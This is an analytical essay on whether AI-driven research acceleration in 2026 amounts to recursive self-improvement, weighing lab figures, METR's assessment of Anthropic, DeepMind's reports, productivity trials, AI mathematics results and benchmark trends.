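Diamandis then asked whether full automation would bring a hard, or sudden, takeoff. Musk replied that "we're in the hard takeoff" already, because there was one AI breakthrough when he went to sleep and another when he woke up. He was more careful a few minutes later, saying that each AI breakthrough follows an S-curve. Growth looks as if it will go to infinity until the returns shrink, and further progress then requires another breakthrough. On that view, a takeoff depends on whether AI can find the next breakthrough itself.

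Musk was also not in the best position to judge. He admitted that xAI was behind its competitors on coding, and that he was late for the interview because of a long meeting about catching up. Coding is the part of AI research that AI does best, so the strongest evidence for his claim was inside other companies.

### Who does each step

AI research is a loop. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics, then designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on specialized chips and judges the result. Whatever works goes into the training of the next model, which can then help with the next round of research.

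People still choose most of the questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude is far behind people at choosing goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so human expertise still mattered. The sessions covered all kinds of programming, not just AI research.

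AI now writes most of the code for experiments and designs some of the experiments. In a project that Anthropic published in April, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

Agents can also look after experiments while they run. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. But Claude cannot add more chips, so an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them when Claude runs it.

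People and AI both judge results. Claude reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. People also review code, but they have become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than they can read it. People still make most of the decisions about which findings to trust and when to give up on an idea.

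Training the next model is the step least visible to outsiders. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

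### How much a faster step speeds up the loop

Two calculations show what to look for in the labs' figures. Both are illustrations with invented numbers.

Suppose the first generation of AI takes T months to build, and each later generation takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. If r is less than 1, the total time for endlessly many generations is

T + Tr + Tr² + … = T/(1 − r)

If the first generation takes 12 months (T = 12) and each later one takes half as long as the one before (r = 0.5), the generations take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never passes 24 months. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument uses this kind of series. At r = 0.9 the total is ten years. At r = 1 every generation takes 12 months, so the total grows without limit.

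A one-time speed-up doesn't produce runaway progress. If AI cuts the time per generation from 12 months to six and then helps no further, r returns to 1. Progress stays twice as fast as before, which is a big change, but it doesn't keep accelerating toward a singularity at a particular date.

Keeping r at 0.5 would also be hard. Suppose that four of the first 12 months are spent waiting for chips to finish a training run, and only the other eight months halve with each generation. The generations then take 12, 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 months, and r climbs from 0.67 towards 1. Because every generation takes more than four months, the total time grows without limit. More chips or more efficient training could shorten the four-month wait, but faster coding could not.

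The second calculation uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose coding takes 30% of research time. If AI made coding instant, the other 70% would remain, and research would go 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. If AI made coding ten times faster, research would already go 1.37 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would have to cut total research time in half.

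Anthropic recognizes this limit but draws a less reassuring conclusion from its own evidence. It thinks that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. People may then spend their time on setting directions, which is a small part of the work. If that part were 5% and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times as fast, even with people still choosing every goal. So human control over the questions does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. The wait for chips is a stronger objection, because it applies to AIs doing research as much as to people.

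### What Anthropic counted

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counted the merged lines it could trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic says its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also count scripts and experimental code.

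In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic wrote in June that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would be unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not save it four years of research.

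A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model gives a cleaner comparison. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is a small example of AI improving how AI is made, and Claude is clearly superhuman at it. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training.

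Anthropic published its broadest figure in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated each kind on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, AI does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. More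 than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and leniency would inflate the result. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the rise is more trustworthy than the level, since leniency would affect both months. But even the rise may look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of "led by AI" in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all into that category by August.

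### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The faster coding matters for the Singularity only if it makes the models improve faster. METR tried to measure this effect at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment.

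METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on those tasks tracks real-world ability.

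The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The "twice as fast" figure also depends on how the index spaces its scores.

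METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by the autumn, but called this substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. If models also improve in proportion to the speed of research, AI had cut the time research takes by about 44%. Instant coding cut it by only 30% in the invented example above, so AI was probably helping with more than code, unless coding took up an unusually large share of the work at Anthropic.

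Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, and if true it suggests that some of the methods work, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

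Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that, according to the company's risk report, AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that version's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

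The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, so it matters only because labs attach safety rules to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

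### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published alongside the new model. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) summarizes the main findings. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization.

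About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI could still have written most of the code, because a person can make the important decisions without typing any of it, by telling an agent what to change, rejecting its first attempt and approving its second. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that across Google, AI generated 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then reviewed it.

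On 29 November DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a very different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the interview, AI was helping researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process ran by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

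Some of the contradiction may come from timing. DeepMind released Argon on 13 October and three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu had seen results that the October report could not include. But the four models were variants that balanced speed and depth differently, not successive generations. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, to mean AI that assists researchers. The setting matters too. A lab that finds in a safety report that AI is speeding up its research may have to take extra precautions, while the same finding in an interview is good publicity.

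The October account deserves more weight because it included measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much AI had helped. Still, the help was probably not negligible, since the same kind of help apparently mattered a great deal at Anthropic.

OpenAI has been vaguer than either. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", which could describe anything from useful coding agents to the start of an intelligence explosion.

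Set side by side, the speed-ups become smaller as the thing measured becomes broader, which is what Amdahl's law predicts.

| What sped up | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| One small training program, after Claude rewrote it | About 52 times | The original program |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times | 2024 |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models, by METR's estimate | About 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |
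| AI progress at Google DeepMind, by its own index | No significant speed-up | Its earlier trend |

### Developers who felt faster

In a March poll, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and a 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt the staff's estimate.

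In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it.

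The developers knew their own code extremely well, so they had little to learn from AI. They also spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Watching a machine write code may feel easier than writing it, and people can mistake less effort for less time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a smaller study that pointed to extra work that is easy to overlook. Agents' code often passed automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, so someone still had to clean it up.

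Those results are for models from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents the newer data behind its estimate of a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. The higher figure comes from programmers who returned from the first trial and the lower one from new recruits, and both were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The method was becoming less reliable, because some developers also withheld tasks where they expected AI to help most.

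The trial also weakens Holz's account of his holiday, but less than it weakens the staff survey. Holz was counting projects rather than estimating his speed, and finished projects are easier to count than hours saved. He was also using newer models on small personal projects, where an agent can start from nothing and nobody else has to approve the result. METR's developers worked on large, mature software with strict standards. Research at a frontier lab is probably somewhere between the two, so Holz's experience is a poor guide to how much faster AI can build AI.

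METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for similar reasons. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were imprecise, and people are bad at estimating this kind of speed-up. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The same gap between activity and results appears across the software industry. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents made developers produce significantly more code but the firms did not ship more software. A frontier lab may turn code into results more efficiently, since customers, managers and old systems slow ordinary firms down, but that doesn't mean its results grow in proportion to its code.

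### AI as a researcher

In some of the most impressive experiments, AI does the research itself. Anthropic's April project on weak supervisors measured how much of the gap could be closed between what a weaker model achieved alone and what a stronger one achieved with correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing.

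The agents had far more working hours than two people get in a week, but they would have this advantage in a real lab too, since they can work in parallel. The more serious limitation is that their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. It is common in AI research for a method to work on a small model and fail on a large one.

The project is still strong evidence that AI can do original research when it has a score to aim for. The score had a clear floor and ceiling, so an agent could try an idea, see whether the score rose and try another. Much of the work of making a model more capable is also trial and error against a score, so agents can probably do some of that too, though choosing which problems are worth scoring takes a different skill.

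Anthropic has tested a narrower kind of research judgment and sees early signs of improvement. It found 129 moments in research sessions from January to March when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models each session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

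Those moments favored the models, because Anthropic had chosen ones where the researchers went wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a working week contained equal numbers of both kinds, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would have the better idea 42% of the time, which would make it valuable to consult but not yet a replacement for the researcher.

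Anthropic's test concerns the next step in an investigation already under way, where mistakes soon become apparent. It may take months to find out whether a project is worth starting, and both AI and people have far fewer chances to learn from that sort of feedback. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgment to choose problems well. It adds that AI might eventually learn research taste, as it learned to explain jokes after failing for a time.

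### Which parts of the loop have closed?

Anthropic has very nearly automated its coding. Claude writes more than 80% of the code, while engineers mostly direct and review. Agents can also design, run and improve experiments better than skilled people when the goal is fixed and the score is reliable, at least on small models. At Google, people remained more closely involved, even in coding.

People still choose most of the goals, decide which results to believe, and are needed for the most important parts of training a new model. 2026 therefore does not meet Chalmers's core definition of the Singularity, in which AI improves AI with little human help.

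It is harder to tell whether the gains compound. METR's estimate is the best evidence that they do, since the models improved faster and AI seems to have caused most of the change. But METR compared one recent year with the period before it, and a single rise in speed is not enough to estimate r. So far, a one-off doubling would look the same as the start of an accelerating series. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure the next two or three generations in the same way and check whether each took less time than the last to make a similar gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

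Investors are betting that AI will become able to improve itself without human help. In August Axios reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several top researchers to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate AI research and to use its system first on its own designs. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a similar purpose. Both companies' plans make sense only if AI cannot yet do this research on its own.

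Musk was therefore right in March that people were doing less of the work and that it was not fully automated. "Hard takeoff" was a large exaggeration for a process that, by METR's estimate, had doubled the pace at one company by the autumn. Full automation will almost certainly not arrive by the end of 2026, his earlier date, because in August people were still involved in all the research work that Anthropic measured. His later date, 2027, is harder to dismiss, because the year has not yet begun and the share of that work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

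## Did AI's abilities jump in 2026?

If AI research sped up inside the labs, the models should have improved faster. In mathematics, AI could solve extremely hard test problems written by experts by the end of 2025, according to *FrontierMath* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It had also solved a few previously unsolved problems, but it was unclear how much those mattered or how hard people had tried to solve them. Less than a year later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Scores on several general tests also rose steeply.

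### Three tests, early and late

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win, so memorized facts help very little. The score also depends on how many moves the player takes compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

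Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The setup is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and controls what the model can keep in memory. The 30-point gap between this setup and the standard one suggests that some of Astra's errors with the standard setup came from the software rather than poor reasoning. But the standard setup is the fairer basis for comparison because every model uses it.

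*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on something closer to ordinary work. It gave them real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often people judged the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for two models from earlier in the autumn.

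Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions at the edge of expert knowledge in many fields, with short answers that a computer can mark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a score of 8% for the best model. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools such as search and code execution.

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% |
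| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |

These figures don't exactly measure the change from January to December. The gain on the Last Exam took 22 months, so part of it came in 2025, and some of it came from the tools. The tests' design also partly explains the low starting scores. The Last Exam excluded questions that models of the time could answer, and ARC-AGI-3 uses games chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI. Scores on a test built around current failures almost have to start near zero, and the first models to overcome those failures then seem to leap ahead.

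The Remote Labor Index is less open to this objection because its projects come from a real market. That makes its rise the most impressive of the three. Scores on it also have the most room left to improve.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI's mathematical results became more significant during the year. Many of the early results answered questions posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left hundreds of short, self-contained problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes these problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August. The best known was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the answer.

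In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning. In September, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for the first time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids have solutions that "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed becomes infinite.

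That month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that AI's abilities had improved dramatically within months, enough to solve major problems in many fields. The signatories had no wish to flatter the AI companies, which the declaration attacks for using mathematics as a benchmark.

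The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule that would tightly limit the error in this estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. In technical terms, the hypothesis is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians had published many theorems that depend on the hypothesis being true.

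Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, and people contributed a great deal to it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's description of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account that he started the search in an easier setting, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion near the end. In August, Anthropic had reported on an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result. The proof is therefore good evidence of what a strong number theorist can do with Claude, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone.

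### How anyone can trust 17 million lines

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language, and a computer can check them mechanically. He released no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A computer check can still mislead, for example if the code proves something slightly different from the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through four possible problems within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the vetted statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a bug in Lean itself is very unlikely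 to explain the result. The communities declared "full confidence" in it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and found that they rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This is stricter than the checking that most human proofs get. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that another expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

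Lean checks only the code. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. This mismatch doesn't make the checked theorem false, but it means that Lean did not check the written argument.

Understanding the Riemann proof will take longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to it, written with help from three AI systems, still leaves thirteen steps unproved in readable form. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, considers this gap a sign of the Singularity. According to *AI奇点已经到来？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he defines the Singularity as the point where science and technology advance faster than people can understand them, and he thinks its early stages have begun. The Riemann proof fits that definition well, but one such proof is not enough to mark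 a new era, because mathematicians have accepted proofs that no person could check by hand since 1976, when a computer helped prove the four-color theorem.

### Two results in computer science

The second major discovery concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem starts with a list of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices, such as "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or hire the band". The task is to determine whether some set of choices meets every condition. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, and 30 choices already give about a billion. Better methods had reduced the increase in work for each extra choice from 100% to about 31%.

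According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, such improvements have a limit, because each extra choice must increase the work in the worst case by at least some fixed percentage above zero. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted this by finding a method for which the percentage shrinks toward zero as the problem grows. The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) notes that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, remains open. With the new method, the work can still grow too fast to be practical.

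Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for decades to argue that better methods for many other problems could not exist. Those arguments no longer hold, although the problems may still be hard. Anthropic's model had found the core of its own refutation of the hypothesis, without human input, ten days before OpenAI published. Lean checked OpenAI's proof, and Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler versions within days. So people understood this result quickly, unlike the Riemann proof, and finding it required much less human help.

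The third discovery concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into the frequencies that make it up. Phones, medical scanners and music compression depend on it. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n measurements, where log n is roughly the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. For a million measurements, log n is about 20.

On 6 October OpenAI published a method that needs very slightly fewer steps than the fast Fourier transform (FFT). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the number of steps as n times log n raised to a power just below 1. For a million measurements the saving would be less than one step in a billion, and Aaronson does not expect anyone to deploy the method soon. The result matters because it shows that a saving is possible. On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for the linear-circuit model, the standard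 way of counting steps. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) reports that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough and that no method can use fewer. Lean checked the November proof. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the number of operations falls to less than a quarter in principle. Constant factors that the analysis ignores could easily cancel the gain in practice.

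People did very little of the work on the October method beyond choosing the question. OpenAI released it as one of 372 results and said that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

That release also shows how often the AI failed, which most announcements leave out. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 on which it made progress were roughly 9% of the total. OpenAI counted about 234 of the 372 (63%) as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. At release, 42% of the 372 had a complete Lean certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.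 They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. A mathematician who solved 6% of the major open problems across the subject would be the greatest in history, so the high failure rate does not make the performance less superhuman.

### Who counted 333 problems?

Musk's "Yes" of 28 November was a response to a count of solved mathematics problems, not to a particular proof. According to 机器之心, an X user called @atareh had posted an animated chart of open mathematics problems solved since 1880. By 26 November it showed 333, of which 149 were solved in 2026, most of them with AI's help. Another user reposted the video, added a chart of famous problems and Erdős problems solved since 2000, and asked whether we had entered the Singularity, which was the question Musk answered.

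The chart has 184 problems for the 146 years from 1880 to 2025, or about 1.3 a year. Taken at face value, it shows that 2026 was nearly 120 times as productive as the average earlier year. But neither 机器之心 nor RT en Español explains how @atareh chose the problems, and the comparison depends heavily on that choice.

Mathematicians solved far more than 184 open problems in those 146 years, but many were solved before they became famous, and nobody keeps a complete list. Recent solutions are much easier to find because AI companies announce them, sometimes by the hundred, and enthusiasts record them the same day. There were also far fewer mathematicians in 1880 than there are now, so an average over the whole period is easy to exceed.

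2026's share of the mathematics depends heavily on which problems @atareh listed. 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026) reports that AI agents solved about 2,400 problems in 48 hours on Left to Solve, a website that collects tens of thousands of open problems. 机器之心 reports 909 in two days for the same site. If the list had included problems like these, 2026 would have accounted for nearly all of the mathematics on it since 1880.

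A rough calculation shows how much selection could shrink the jump. If the chart missed nine out of ten comparable problems from before 2026, the old rate would be about 12.6 a year, and 2026 would be 12 times as productive. If also only one in five of the 2026 problems is as significant as the older ones, that falls to a little over twice as productive. These proportions are invented but not absurd, and the chart cannot rule them out. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* avoids part of this difficulty by asking mathematicians to sort open problems by significance in advance.

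Damon Binder, who researches AI risk at the funder Coefficient Giving, gives a better count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). He looked at problems ranked among the 300 most important. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that 95 of them were solved in 2026. AI, alone or with people, solved 88, and people working alone solved seven. If only those seven would have been solved without AI, then AI made the year's total about 14 times as high. That probably overstates AI's effect, because some of the people who used it would have solved something without it.

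Binder also estimates that AI made about 25 years of normal progress in six months. The estimate depends on how open problems are ranked, which is uncertain. Leech and colleagues, for example, use a ranking in which language models compare problems in pairs, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) warns that the result is not a consensus of experts. OpenAI's October release claimed 90 of the 500 problems on that list. Two separate counts by importance show a large jump, so selection exaggerated the jump in @atareh's chart but did not create it.

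François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected to the chart for a different reason. He called it ignorant and designed to attract attention, though he is optimistic about AI that proves theorems. He thinks the chart implies that 2026 brought more mathematical progress than the previous hundred-odd years combined. That slightly overstates it, since the chart counts 149 solved problems for 2026 and 184 for the earlier period. But his main point is right. In that earlier period mathematicians created game theory, information theory, algebraic topology and much else. A count of solved problems gives almost no credit for new theories, which let people ask questions that nobody could have listed beforehand.

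### A break, or a steep trend?

A steady gain in ability can produce a sudden jump in scores. If each month of progress doubles a model's odds of completing a task, starting at 1 to 32, its success rate goes from 3% to 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50% and 67%. The rate rises by only 3 points in the first month but by 17 in each of the last two.

Counts of solved problems exaggerate jumps in ability even more, because a problem is either solved or not. An AI that is slightly too weak for a hundred problems solves none of them, and a slightly stronger one may solve them all in a month. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) treats the events of 2026 as part of a trend. Three years earlier, AI could not reliably add two numbers, and a year earlier it had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. When AI had solved only a few new problems,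 Epoch AI expected it to solve more soon.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index corrects for some of this. It uses the results of many models on many benchmarks to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the scores as well as possible. Once models get nearly everything right on an easy benchmark, the harder ones determine their place on the index. Progress on the index is therefore much smoother than on a single test, though its units are still arbitrary.

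METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before rests largely on Anthropic's version of this index. With other companies' models included, progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. That figure is more relevant here because Musk's claim is about AI in general. At that pace, a year brings about as much progress as 17 months used to. That is a noticeable acceleration, but the old trend would have reached the same level five months later.

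METR's own measure, the time horizon, has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a person. METR collects software tasks, has skilled people do them, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The horizon is the task length at which this chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. A horizon of three hours at 80% means that the model completes four out of five tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

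METR found in its original 2025 study that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a pace of slightly more than threefold a year. In spring 2026, one model, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, roughly doubled the 80% horizon, well ahead of the experts' forecast. But models are released at irregular intervals, so months without any gain may follow a jump. The measure also becomes less precise as horizons lengthen, because it needs tasks longer than the model can handle, and paying experts to spend days on each one is expensive.

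Neither measure shows the near-vertical line in @atareh's chart. Most likely, AI's general ability grew somewhat faster than before and in 2026 reached the level needed to start solving famous open problems. This was a much sharper break with the past for mathematicians than for AI. AI's underlying growth shows no sign yet of being the kind that would reach infinity at a finite date.

### Where the best models still fail

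*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a test by Google researchers, has 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers built them from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

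Occasional random errors are enough to cause a drop like this. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets the same question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. A person who has answered an easy question correctly four times would hardly ever get it wrong the fifth time. These errors matter most when nobody checks the work, and least in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean rejects the bad attempts.

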